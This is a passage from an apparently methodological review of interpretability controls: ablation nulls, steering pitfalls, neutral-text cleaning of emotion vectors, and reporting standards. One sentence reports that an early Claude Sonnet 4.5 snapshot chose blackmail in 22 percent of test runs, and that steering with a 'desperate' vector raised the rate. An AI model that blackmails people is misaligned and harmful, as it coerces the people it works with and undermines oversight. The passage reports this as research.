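| Linear probe, full space | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |

The PCA subspace did worse than the full space in every model, so reducing the number of dimensions cannot explain the supervised subspace's gain. The directions of greatest variance were also poor at distinguishing personas. The supervised subspace had the advantage of using the labels, so a subspace refitted to shuffled labels would be a closer null.

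Neither comparison would detect a confound. The training and test conversations used the same personas and topics, so the supervised subspace may partly capture the wording of the instructions that defined each persona. The gain also doesn't appear on every task. On single-sentence sentiment classification, the supervised subspace changed AUROC by between −0.063 and +0.013. Sun and colleagues do not claim that the models use the subspace.

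### Ablation as a test of use

If a network relies on a direction to produce some behaviour, removing the direction should change the behaviour. The test has five steps:

1. Estimate the direction or subspace on training texts, and choose the layers at which to remove it.
2. Run the model on held-out prompts without any change and record the behaviour, such as whether it refuses.
3. Run it again on the same prompts, projecting the direction or subspace out of every activation at those layers.
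4. Repeat step 3 with many null subspaces, keeping the layers, the number of dimensions and the size of the change the same.
5. For each prompt, take the difference between the ablated and unchanged results. Resample the prompts to get a confidence interval for the average difference, and compare that average with the null ones.

Step 5 needs both the interval and the null comparison. The forum study of within-class components used only the interval, which can show that ablation changed the behaviour, but not whether ablating some other direction would have changed it as much.

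*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction associated with replies that "derail" and removed it from all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can restore a direction removed at only one. The experiment ran twice, with the direction fitted on a different half of the items each time. Derailed replies fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one run and from 23 to 5 in the other. No item changed from a reply that stayed on track to one that derailed, so approximate 95 percent intervals for the reductions are 12 to 36 and 23 to 49 percentage points.

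Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed replies, close to the original numbers. It still changed the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies, so it did affect the model. But each run used only one random direction, and giving both vectors a length of one did not match the size of the change, because the amount that ablation removes depends on how far the activations extend along the vector.

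### Matching the amount removed

If a direction accounts for 5 percent of the activations' squared length in 4,096 dimensions, ablating it typically moves an activation about 14 times as far as ablating a random direction. The behaviour might therefore change only because the disturbance was larger.

One remedy is to draw null directions from the leading principal components and keep those along which the activations extend about as far as they do along the probe direction. Another is to subtract from each activation a random vector of the same length as the part that the real ablation removes. This tests whether a disturbance of that size is enough to produce the effect, though it no longer removes a fixed direction. A third option is to match by KL divergence, as Luo and colleagues do, but this can hide a real difference if the direction normally plays a role in the unrelated prompts.

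The control must also match the number of dimensions and layers. Henry first compared ablating layers chosen by a new method with ablating one control layer, and the chosen layers did better in 94.5 percent of cases. But the method often chose several layers, some much deeper than the control. When Henry used one control layer of similar depth for each chosen layer, the chosen layers did better in only 53.3 percent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance.

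Setting a component to zero can also be a poor way to remove the difference between two classes. Suppose positive texts have a component of 6 along the direction and negative texts have a component of 4. Zero is far below both values, so ablation would make both classes look like extremely negative texts. Setting the component to 5 would also remove the difference, but would keep both classes within their original range.

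*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a scale for such changes, on which +1 is the original value, 0 is the midpoint between the classes and −1 is the value for the opposite class. In this example, setting the component to zero gives −5 for positive texts and +5 for negative ones. Replacing a component with its average over a dataset can also miss the midpoint, for instance if one class is more common. Reporting where the ablation falls on this scale makes its effect easier to interpret.

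### When ablation has no effect

A network may rely on a direction even if removing it barely changes the behaviour, because later layers can restore the signal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads, but it was incomplete and varied considerably.

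Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is already present before the ablation. Suppose a signal adds 3 to the gap between the right and wrong answers, and a later component responds to the signal by subtracting 1, leaving a gap of 2. Removing the signal also stops the subtraction, so the gap falls by 2 instead of 3. The later component responds to its input in the same way as before, but it seems to compensate for the ablation.

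They tested this on true/false questions in four models. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to changes in it, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. The researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so these fractions may not hold for other components. Still, this opposition is a specific reason why ablation can underestimate how much a direction contributes.

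A null result can also occur because other directions carry the same information, or because the direction was badly estimated. In Gemma-2-2b, where Henry's ablation left the concept as readable as before, unchanged behaviour would be weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept. Researchers can check whether the information remains by training a new probe on later layers after the ablation. If the probe still works, they can try removing the direction at every later layer or removing a larger subspace. A null result is also inconclusive if its confidence interval includes large effects.

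### When steering works

Steering along a direction can change the behaviour even if the network does not normally use that direction to produce it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an intervention can work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

For example, suppose coordinate 1 differs by 2 between positive and negative texts but has no effect on the output, while coordinate 2 affects the output but is the same for all texts. Copying the component along (1, 1)/√2 from a positive text into a negative one raises both coordinates by 1. The output changes because coordinate 2 has changed, which never happens with ordinary texts.

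*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recommends comparing such an intervention with copying the entire activation from the other text. In the example, copying everything would change only coordinate 1, so the output would not change. A direction's effect can also exceed the whole activation's when the rest of the activation has the opposite effect on the output. If two texts differ by (2, 1) and the output is coordinate 1 minus coordinate 2, copying everything changes the output by 1, but copying coordinate 1 alone changes it by 2.

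Directions trained to maximize an intervention's effect often have a larger effect than copying the entire activation. In one benchmark, their median score was two to three times as high. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such directions even at places in the network where copying the entire activation had no significant effect. Training the directions to match a target effect, instead of maximizing the effect, removed most of the excess.

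Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to steering directions for formality, politeness and sentiment, and the behaviour barely changed. Conversely, a direction can affect a model's accuracy without being useful for steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) erased a direction linked to medical errors, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but steering along a fixed direction did not correct the errors.

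The behavioural measure can also be misleading. When Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy directions on new questions, the models disagreed more with users who were wrong, as intended. But in three of four tests, the models also became less likely to give the correct answer when the user was right. The steering may have made the models more contrary instead of more truthful, and a test using only mistaken users would not have shown the difference.

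## A worked case: emotion directions cleaned with neutral text

Research on emotion in language models has combined the two controls. Researchers run PCA on texts without emotional content, then orthogonalize their emotion directions against the leading components. The neutral texts serve as a class in which emotion is absent, so whatever varies among them should be something else. This addresses the main weakness of running PCA within a concept's classes, where the concept itself may be what varies most.

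In the three-coordinate example, if neutral texts vary mostly in length and not at all in the concept, the first component is the length axis, and removing it leaves the concept axis.

### How the emotion vectors are built

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used this procedure to study Claude Sonnet 4.5, in work summarized in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters feeling each one. They then fed the stories back in and recorded the activations, from which they derived one vector for each emotion. An early snapshot of the model chose blackmail in 22 percent of runs in a set of test scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

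Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes the method in detail and reprints the original prompts. It has five steps:

1. Generate 205,200 stories, covering every combination of the 171 emotions and 100 topics, without naming the emotion in the text.
2. Average the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
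3. Average over each emotion's stories and subtract the mean over all emotions.
4. Run PCA on activations from emotionally neutral dialogues, and keep the leading components that together explain 50 percent of the variance.
5. Project those components out of every emotion vector.

According to Hollowell, the last two steps are there because Sofroniew and colleagues found that confounds unrelated to emotion could influence scores along the raw vectors. The neutral texts are conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and the prompt for them forbids feelings, charged language and pleasantries.

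Later studies use two results for Claude as points of comparison. The first principal component of the emotion vectors correlates with human ratings of valence (pleasantness) at 0.81, and the second correlates with ratings of arousal (how activated the person is) at 0.66. Both results come from cleaned vectors, so they don't show how much the cleaning contributed.

### Replications in open models

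Hollowell repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant, using newly generated stories and 500 new neutral dialogues. The first three principal components of the cleaned vectors explained 26.7, 13.4 and 11.6 percent of the variance. The first two figures are close to those for Claude, about 27 and 14 percent.

Cleaning removed 18 percent of the raw vectors' total squared length, so a typical vector kept a cosine of about 0.9 with its raw version. Hollowell used the cleaned vectors for nearly all of the analysis but also gives some correlations for the raw ones:

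| Correlation with human ratings | Raw | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| First component with valence, layer 31 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Second component with arousal, layer 31 | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| First component with valence, input embeddings | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| Second component with arousal, input embeddings | 0.282 | 0.179 |

At layer 31, the main layer in the study, the correlations with valence and arousal were already high before cleaning and rose slightly after it. The overall arrangement of emotions in Gemma therefore doesn't depend on the cleaning. The correlations are based on only 45 emotions, and Hollowell gives no confidence interval for the change. In the input embeddings, cleaning strengthened the correlation with valence but weakened the one with arousal.

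The cleaned vectors also respond to more than emotion. Hollowell scored 47,274 documents and found the highest-scoring token for each vector. For 52.6 percent of the vectors, that token was a numeral, punctuation mark, function word or whitespace. This is partly a property of extreme scores. When the same procedure was applied to both, random directions peaked on such tokens 66.0 percent of the time and emotion vectors 51.5 percent. Hollowell didn't repeat the count with raw vectors, so it is unclear whether cleaning reduced the problem.

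In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and both models processed both sets of stories. At the best layer, the first component's correlation with valence was between 0.72 and 0.83 for every pairing of model and stories. Its correlation with arousal depended on which model wrote the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's stories but never exceeding 0.21 with those from Apertus.

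They estimated the neutral components from only 40 stories and applied the same 50 percent rule. They don't report how many components they removed or any results for raw vectors, so we can't tell what the cleaning did. It may have left a large source of variance in the vectors. In Apertus-8B with Gemma's stories, the valence correlation stayed between 0.0894 and 0.0895 from layer 2 to layer 8, so the first component was probably the same direction in all those layers, and it had little to do with valence.

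A comparison with chance can't isolate the effect of cleaning either. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) adapted the emotion-vector method to compare real legal depositions with simulated ones. Emotion scores over time in real and simulated testimony had a mean correlation of 0.148, higher than in any of 1,000 comparisons with the time order permuted. This is evidence that the two kinds of testimony share some structure over time. Testing whether neutral-text cleaning improves the match would require computing the same correlation with both raw and cleaned vectors.

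### Raw and cleaned directions side by side

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) compared raw and cleaned directions throughout. They used GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments labelled by emotion, to build directions for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each direction is the mean activation for one emotion minus the average of the means for the other seven. To clean the directions, they ran PCA on 12,810 comments labelled neutral and applied the 50 percent rule.

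They also built a valence direction by subtracting the average of four negative emotions (sadness, anger, fear and disgust) from the average of four positive ones (joy, love, excitement and gratitude). The table gives the main results. All rows except the first use TweetEval, a dataset of tweets labelled positive or negative.

| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
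| AUROC for one emotion against the rest, averaged over layers | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine between valence and sentiment directions | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Accuracy of a sentiment probe on the eight emotion scores (%) | 88.66 | 87.99 | 90.70 | 90.09 |
| Effect of steering along valence | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |
| Extra accuracy loss from size-matched ablation (points) | 2.39 | 2.23 | 1.10 | 1.19 |

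Cleaning made each emotion direction much better at detecting its own emotion. Khan and colleagues chose the layer for their other tests using only the cleaned directions, which could favour cleaning at that layer. The AUROC figures in the table average over all layers, so this choice doesn't affect them.

The valence direction also moved much closer to the sentiment direction, a difference of means between positive and negative tweets. The same happened on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, where the cosine rose from 0.041 to 0.599 in the smaller model and from 0.232 to 0.551 in the larger one.

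Yet cleaning the directions did not improve sentiment probes. Khan and colleagues scored each text along the eight directions and trained a logistic regression on the scores. The probe was 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points less accurate with cleaned directions in all four combinations of model and dataset, though AUROC was nearly the same.

These findings are compatible if the neutral component contaminated all the raw directions. A probe with eight scores can correct for that, unlike a single direction, by giving some scores positive weights and others negative ones so that their shares of the neutral component cancel. Cleaning the directions beforehand then removes a component that the probe would have learned to cancel anyway.

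Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained classifiers to correct the model's own sentiment judgements. The classifiers used the eight emotion scores and the model's sentiment margin, which is its log-probability of answering "positive" minus that of answering "negative". On tweets, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 85.88 percent to 92.14 with raw directions and 92.09 with cleaned ones. Raw directions did better in seven of eight tests, but never by more than 0.3 points. Four of the eight tests applied the classifiers to Amazon reviews without retraining, and there neither version consistently beat a classifier that used the margin alone.

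### One component with 99 percent of the variance

At the layers Khan and colleagues selected, the first neutral component explained 99.7 percent of the variance in neutral text in the smaller model and 99.1 percent in the larger one. The 50 percent rule therefore removed only one direction, and any threshold up to 99 percent would have done the same.

Most of the raw valence direction seems to have lain along this component. If the sentiment direction has no part along it, then

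raw cosine = cleaned cosine × √(1 − share removed)

where the share is the part of the valence direction's squared length that lay along the neutral component. The TweetEval cosines imply a share of about 99 percent in the smaller model and 94 percent in the larger one.

Khan and colleagues gave every steering vector the same length, at most 5 percent of the activation's, and measured the change in the sentiment margin. The raw valence direction never had a larger effect than the strongest of 50 random directions, because nearly all of its length was in a component that barely affected sentiment. The cleaned direction had a larger effect than all 50 in every test. A researcher who tested only the raw direction could have concluded that valence has no special effect on these models.

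Khan and colleagues don't identify the component, but it could plausibly reflect text length. They averaged over all the tokens in a text except special and padding tokens, so the large first-token activation described earlier could have produced such a component. Hollowell started averaging at the 50th token, and cleaning made much less difference, although the models and texts were also different. It would be easy to check whether scores along the component correlate with length. If they do, leaving out the first token might achieve most of what the cleaning did.

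### Removing the emotion subspace

To test whether the models rely on these directions, Khan and colleagues removed the subspace that the eight directions span. This subspace has seven dimensions because the eight raw differences sum to zero. On 600 tweets, removing the raw subspace lowered accuracy by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Removing the cleaned subspace lowered it by 8.67 and 7.00 points, and removing random seven-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.78 and 0.46.

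However, removing the raw emotion subspace also took away much more of the activations' squared length than removing a random subspace did: 4.66 versus 0.77 percent in the smaller model, and 8.10 versus 0.35 percent in the larger one. Khan and colleagues therefore removed only a fraction of the emotion component from each text, chosen to match the size of the random removal. Judging from the averages, that fraction was about 40 percent of the raw component in the smaller model and 20 percent in the larger one.

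With sizes matched, removing the raw component lowered accuracy in the two models by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than random removal did, and removing the cleaned component lowered it by 2.23 and 1.19 points more. All four effects were significant at the 0.05 level after a Holm correction, which adjusts p-values for the number of tests, here eight. The evidence for the larger model is weak, with adjusted p-values of 0.042 and 0.048. Its confidence intervals also included zero once Khan and colleagues widened them to cover all eight tests. They call the analysis exploratory because they had inspected these tweets before.

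On 600 sentences from SST-2, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points for the raw component and 0.15 and 0.40 points for the cleaned one. None of these effects remained significant after the correction.

Cleaning did not clearly change the results of this test. On TweetEval, it changed the extra loss by −0.16 points in one model and +0.09 in the other, but the 95 percent interval for each loss was about two points wide. So cleaning can make a direction a much better detector without visibly changing the effect of removing it.

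The comparison with random subspaces doesn't show whether the effect is specific to emotion. Between 57 and 67 percent of the squared length of the TweetEval sentiment direction lay inside the emotion subspaces, compared with about 1 percent or less for random ones. Removing the emotion subspaces therefore also removed much of the sentiment direction, and Khan and colleagues don't claim to have found a mechanism unique to emotion. A subspace built from shuffled emotion labels and cleaned in the same way would be a closer control.

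### The 50 percent rule

There is no theoretical reason to set the threshold at 50 percent of the neutral variance. Suppose neutral texts in the three-coordinate example have variances of 4 for the concept, 9 for length and 1 for noise. Length accounts for 64 percent of the total, so a 50 percent threshold removes only length. A 90 percent threshold would also remove the concept, leaving nothing of the difference of means.

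A threshold can also be too low. If text format accounts for 55 percent of the neutral variance and length for 40 percent, the rule removes format but leaves length. In a slightly different sample, where the shares are 48 and 47 percent, it removes both. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis with several thresholds, unless one component dominates, as it did in the Qwen models. Even there, Khan and colleagues did not test whether another threshold would have changed which layers they selected.

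The number of components kept depends on the number of neutral texts. PCA on 40 texts can find at most 39 components. If activations were pure noise with equal variance in 4,096 dimensions, explaining 50 percent of the variance would take about 18 components with 40 texts and about 180 with 500. Real activations have a few much stronger components, so the counts will usually be lower, but the same 50 percent threshold can still give quite different subspaces in two studies.

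Removing extra noise components does little harm, since 180 random directions out of 4,096 hold only 4.4 percent of a vector's squared length on average. A small sample is more likely to do harm through poor estimates of the weaker confounds, which leave those confounds in the emotion vectors.

A larger sample won't help with a confound that hardly varies in neutral text. The prompt for the emotional stories requires the writer to convey the emotion through cues such as behaviour, dialogue and physical sensations, so a "fear" vector may partly represent a racing heart. Hollowell found signs of this. The 20 top-scoring passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors gave 320 peak tokens, of which only 72 were distinct, and Hollowell describes the vectors as behaving like a single racing-heart detector. Conversations about programming or geography rarely mention heartbeats, so PCA on them is unlikely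 to find the racing-heart component.

### Neutral texts that vary in emotion

Activations on neutrally worded text may still contain the concept. The neutral dialogues in the Anthropic procedure start from the same 100 topics as the stories, including an eviction notice, a deceased parent's bucket list and an unexpected gift from a former student. Even a matter-of-fact conversation about an eviction may produce different activations from one about a gift, and part of that difference may be valence. If so, PCA would include that valence difference in the neutral variation, and the projection would remove it from the emotion vectors.

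GoEmotions carries a similar risk, because a comment that raters labelled neutral may still be mildly favourable or unfavourable. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning could discard information about sentiment. Their cleaned probes were slightly less accurate, which is consistent with this.

If the concept varies more than any confound among the supposedly neutral texts, the rule can remove the concept and leave the confound, as within-class PCA did in the earlier example where the concept varied most. The earlier check on confound directions also applies here. If a neutral component separates pleasant from unpleasant texts of the same length and format, it probably contains some valence. Hollowell has released the 500 neutral dialogues and the raw and cleaned vectors, so other researchers can run this check on Gemma.

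## Reporting the controls beside a subspace finding

Several of the emotion studies don't let readers tell what the cleaning did, because they give results only for cleaned vectors or leave out how many components they removed. To judge a claim that a network represents a concept in a k-dimensional subspace, a reader needs:

- the method that estimated the subspace, the layer, the number of texts and the rule that set k
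- the held-out score before and after each control, with the share of squared length that the control left
- the list of confounds, and for each confound direction, its split-half agreement, how well it predicts the confound on held-out texts, and how well it predicts the concept when the confound is fixed
- the number of components removed, the rule that set it, and the result under at least one other rule
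- results for each language, topic or other nuisance group beside the pooled result
- the null directions or subspaces, the rule for drawing them, and the spread of their scores
- an interval over data samples, and the range over prompt wordings, which can matter more than sampling error

An interval over data samples should cover the whole procedure. Researchers should split the texts first and then resample within each part, because resampling before the split can put copies of one text in both parts and inflate the held-out score. They should also keep related texts together and estimate the confound directions again for each resample. If they keep the directions fixed, the interval covers only the error in scoring.

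### Baselines for explained variance

Papers often support a claim about dimension with the percentage of variance that the first few components explain. When PCA runs on group means, this percentage depends heavily on the number of groups. With K means, at most K − 1 components have any variance. If the variance is spread evenly among them, the first m components explain m/(K − 1) of it. The first component therefore always explains all the variance when there are two groups, and at least half when there are three.

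Researchers should also state which variance they are reporting. In the three-coordinate example, one component explains 100 percent of the variance between the two class means but only 31 percent of the total variance.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a baseline of this kind in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They built vectors for six emotions in three models that read both text and images, separately for each of seven sources, including stories, photographs of faces and synthetic scenes. They cleaned the vectors with the 50 percent rule for neutral components. The first component of the six vectors explained 30 to 46 percent of their variance, and the first two together explained 55 to 75 percent. They compare the range for two components with the 40 percent expected if five dimensions shared the variance evenly.

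The comparison makes the result look less dramatic. An even spread would mean that all six emotions were equally far apart, so the higher figures mean that some emotions lie closer together than others. In Hollowell's replication, by contrast, the first component explained only 26.7 percent of the variance, but that is far more than the even share of 0.6 percent among 171 emotions.

However, 40 percent is also the lowest value possible for any six vectors, because PCA puts the largest components first. A stricter baseline is to reassign the emotion labels at random, then recompute the means and their components. It is stricter because noise in activations is usually concentrated in a few directions. If six means differed only by noise, the first two components would explain slightly more than 40 percent if that noise were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, and about 70 percent if it were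 spread over only ten.

Xing and colleagues don't report the same percentages for shuffled labels, but other results make pure noise an unlikely explanation. They aligned story-based vectors with image-based ones using five emotions and tested the alignment on the sixth. The alignment beat shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations in 31 of 36 comparisons. This is evidence that the arrangement of the emotions is real, but not that it has two dimensions. They also don't report how many neutral components the 50 percent rule removed, or what the percentages were before cleaning.

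Their results also show why components need intervals. For one set of face photographs, they repeated the analysis on five random subsets of 377 images per emotion and correlated the first component with human ratings of valence:

| Model | Gap between the first two components' shares, full set | Valence correlation over subsets, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4 points | 0.81 ± 0.22 |
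| InternVL3.5 | 8 points | 0.56 ± 0.16 |
| Ministral-3 | 12 points | 0.98 ± 0.01 |

The correlation varied most where the first two components had the most similar variances, as we would expect if sampling noise rotated them towards each other. Reporting only one value for Qwen3-VL would hide this variation.

### A control subspace built from surface form

A concept subspace is easier to judge beside a subspace built the same way from a confound. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 18 reasoning concepts, such as inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P, in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. Three instances of each concept in each form gave 324 texts, which they ran through five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

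Their concept subspace consists of the first ten principal components of the 18 concept means, and the control consists of all five components of the six form means. They correlated the distances between texts with whether the texts differed in concept, and separately with whether they differed in form. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Space | Correlation with concept | Correlation with form |
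|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.43 to 0.53 |
| Concept subspace, 10 dimensions | 0.32 to 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Form subspace, 5 dimensions | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.63 to 0.64 |

Every concept appears equally often in every form, so a constant effect of form cancels out of the concept means. Texts could still have differed by form along the concept directions, so the low correlations with form inside the concept subspace are informative. The difference in number of dimensions doesn't explain the contrast, because the concept subspace still reached 0.29 to 0.36 with only five.

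But these figures come from the same texts that Yuan and Su used to estimate the subspaces. A subspace fitted to shuffled concept labels would probably also show some increase in the correlation with concept, and they don't report one. They did test subspaces on concepts held out from the estimation, which gave correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 in three models. A probe identified the held-out concepts with 29 to 45 percent accuracy, which they compare with 5.6 percent, the chance rate for 18 concepts. The paper doesn't say whether the probe chose among all 18 concepts or only the held-out ones. If it chose only among the held-out ones, chance was 33 percent when there were three, and accuracy in that case was only 38 to 45 percent.

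The ten components explain 85 to 87 percent of the variance between concept means, but the paper gives no baseline. The 18 means can vary along at most 17 dimensions, so ten components would explain 59 percent even if the variance were spread evenly. Yuan and Su conclude that the structure relevant to reasoning takes up about five to ten dimensions of a space with thousands, but they could not have found more than 17 with 18 means.

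They also tested the subspace by intervening while a model processed a text, replacing the activation's component in the concept subspace with the component from the same concept in another form. The model kept 90 to 96 percent of its ten most likely next tokens, compared with 60 to 74 percent when they replaced the ten leading components of ordinary PCA and 44 to 56 percent when they replaced the full activation. These figures are in the abstract. Only the body of the paper reports that the model kept about 99 percent when they replaced the component in a random ten-dimensional subspace.

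That omission matters because replacing an irrelevant subspace would also leave the output unchanged. The high overlap therefore shows only that the swap had little effect on the output, which doesn't establish the paper's claim that the subspace is "causally sufficient" for reasoning. A better test would be to insert the component from a different concept and check whether the output changes to match that concept. Ablating the concept subspace did change the output distribution, with KL divergences of 0.05 to 0.43, but there is no matching figure for random subspaces.

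The intervals also need explaining, because in all five models the reported overlap lies above its own 95 percent confidence interval. For GPT-2 XL, the overlap is 0.904 and the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.89. The estimates and intervals probably average over different layers or pairs of forms. For Mistral-7B, the same estimate appears elsewhere as the result for one pair of forms at the best layer.

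### Claims about a subspace and about its axes

Evidence for a subspace doesn't necessarily support a claim about each axis in it. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) makes this distinction for partial least squares (PLS) regression. PLS finds the direction whose scores covary most with an outcome, removes what that direction explains, and repeats. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki used PLS to predict human ratings of valence, arousal and dominance from static word vectors in English, Polish and Spanish. They then rotated the three resulting axes within their subspace to make them easier to interpret from words.

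Rotation leaves the held-out predictions unchanged, because refitting the regression to the rotated axes changes its weights to offset the rotation. A test of those predictions therefore supports the subspace as a whole. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also test the components one at a time in their original order. They state that a rotated axis has no significance test of its own, and any paper that names a rotated axis should include the same statement.

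They also checked whether ordinary PCA, which doesn't use the ratings, would find the same axes. For the third axis, which in English contrasts technical words such as "industrial" with emotional ones such as "compassion", they compared the 20 most extreme words at each end with those of the first three principal components. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap never exceeded 0.14 in English or Polish and peaked at 0.29 in Spanish.

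They then make "no claim about Dim-1 surviving the PCA control". Dim-1 is the first axis, which for valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant words. The first principal component of the English vectors also partly tracks valence, and they attribute this to a word list chosen to span valence. With this disclaimer, readers can see which part of the finding the control supports.

But the table of overlaps covers only the third axis, so readers can't see how badly the first one did. Word lists are also a weak way to compare directions, because two directions with a fairly high cosine can have different extreme words. It would help to know how much the lists overlap when the same axis is estimated from two halves of the data. Projecting the leading components out of the word vectors and refitting the ratings would test more directly whether the third axis depends on those components.

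The same study shows how much the reported number of dimensions depends on the rule used to choose it. For English valence, PLS predicted 60.1% of the variance in the ratings of held-out words with two components, 61.9% with three and 62.5% with four. A rule that favours small models selects two components, but the third (p ≈ 10⁻²⁴) and fourth (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹) also pass the significance test, because with 13,365 words even a tiny improvement is statistically significant.

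In a simulation where the outcome depended on a single direction, a common rule for choosing the number of partial least squares (PLS) components usually chose five or six with real word vectors and two with uncorrelated data. PLS picks directions by their covariance with the outcome, so it may need several components to reconstruct one direction when coordinates are correlated. Papers should therefore report how much each component adds and shouldn't treat the selected number as the dimension of the concept.

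### A model table

The table below reports both controls for the difference of means in the three-coordinate example. "Equal length" refers to texts of exactly the same length. The last two rows use the version with the variances of the concept and length swapped.

| Direction removed | Its AUROC for the concept, equal length | Squared length left | AUROC before and after | AUROC after, equal length | Conclusion permitted |
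|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0.88 | 0.92 | The direction separates the classes, and not only by length |
| Length, crossed formula | 0.50 | 20% | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.92 | The measured length direction does not explain the separation |
| Length, median split | 0.92 | 8% | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.92 | Separation remains, but the fall may come from losing part of the concept |
| Supposed length, (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.92 | 3% | 0.88, 0.61 | 0.08 | The control failed, because it reversed the concept component |
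| Top within-class component | 0.50 | 20% | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.92 | The largest variation within classes, which tracks length, does not explain the separation |
| Swapped: length, crossed formula | 0.50 | 20% | 0.98, 0.68 | 0.68 | Much of the score came from length, but a weaker separation remains without it |
| Swapped: top within-class component | 0.68 | 80% | 0.98, 0.998 | 0.50 | What remains separates the classes only by length |

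The second column shows whether the removed direction contained the concept. The value should be close to 0.50, but in three rows it isn't. The column doesn't show how much of the concept the direction contained. The median-split direction and the supposed length direction both score 0.92, although the first is only slightly tilted towards the concept and the second is badly tilted. The fifth column distinguishes them.

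In the swapped version, the two controls give opposite results, and a paper that reported only the pooled AUROC would make the direction that tracks only length look better.

These values are exact because the example specifies the whole distribution. A table for real activations would need an interval for each score, and it would need to use narrow length groups or matched pairs instead of texts of exactly equal length. It should also have separate rows for each nuisance group.

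### Wording and selective reporting

The wording of a claim should name what the researchers measured and removed:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The direction works after removal of a length direction that passed its checks | "not explained by the measured length direction" | "independent of length" |
| A new linear probe can't predict length from held-out edited activations | "we found no linearly readable length information" | "we removed length" |
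| AUROC falls to chance after the removal | "we found no separation outside the removed direction" | "the probe only detected length" |
| The axis recurs in three languages | "recurs in the three languages tested" | "universal" |
| Ten components explain 87 percent of the variance between 18 means | "ten components, against 59 percent for an even spread" | "the concept is ten-dimensional" |
| Ablation changes refusals more than matched null directions do | "removing the direction reduced refusals on these prompts" | "this is the model's refusal mechanism" |

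A result from only one layer can be a sign of selective reporting. If a model has 32 layers and their scores vary independently by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. Scores in neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces the bias. Still, plotting all layers takes little work, and researchers can choose the layer on separate data. Yuan and Su plot their full-space correlations for every layer but give the subspace results only for each model's best layer.

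Readers should also be wary when a paper subtracts several confounds one at a time in only one order, or reports cosines between directions only after Gram–Schmidt.
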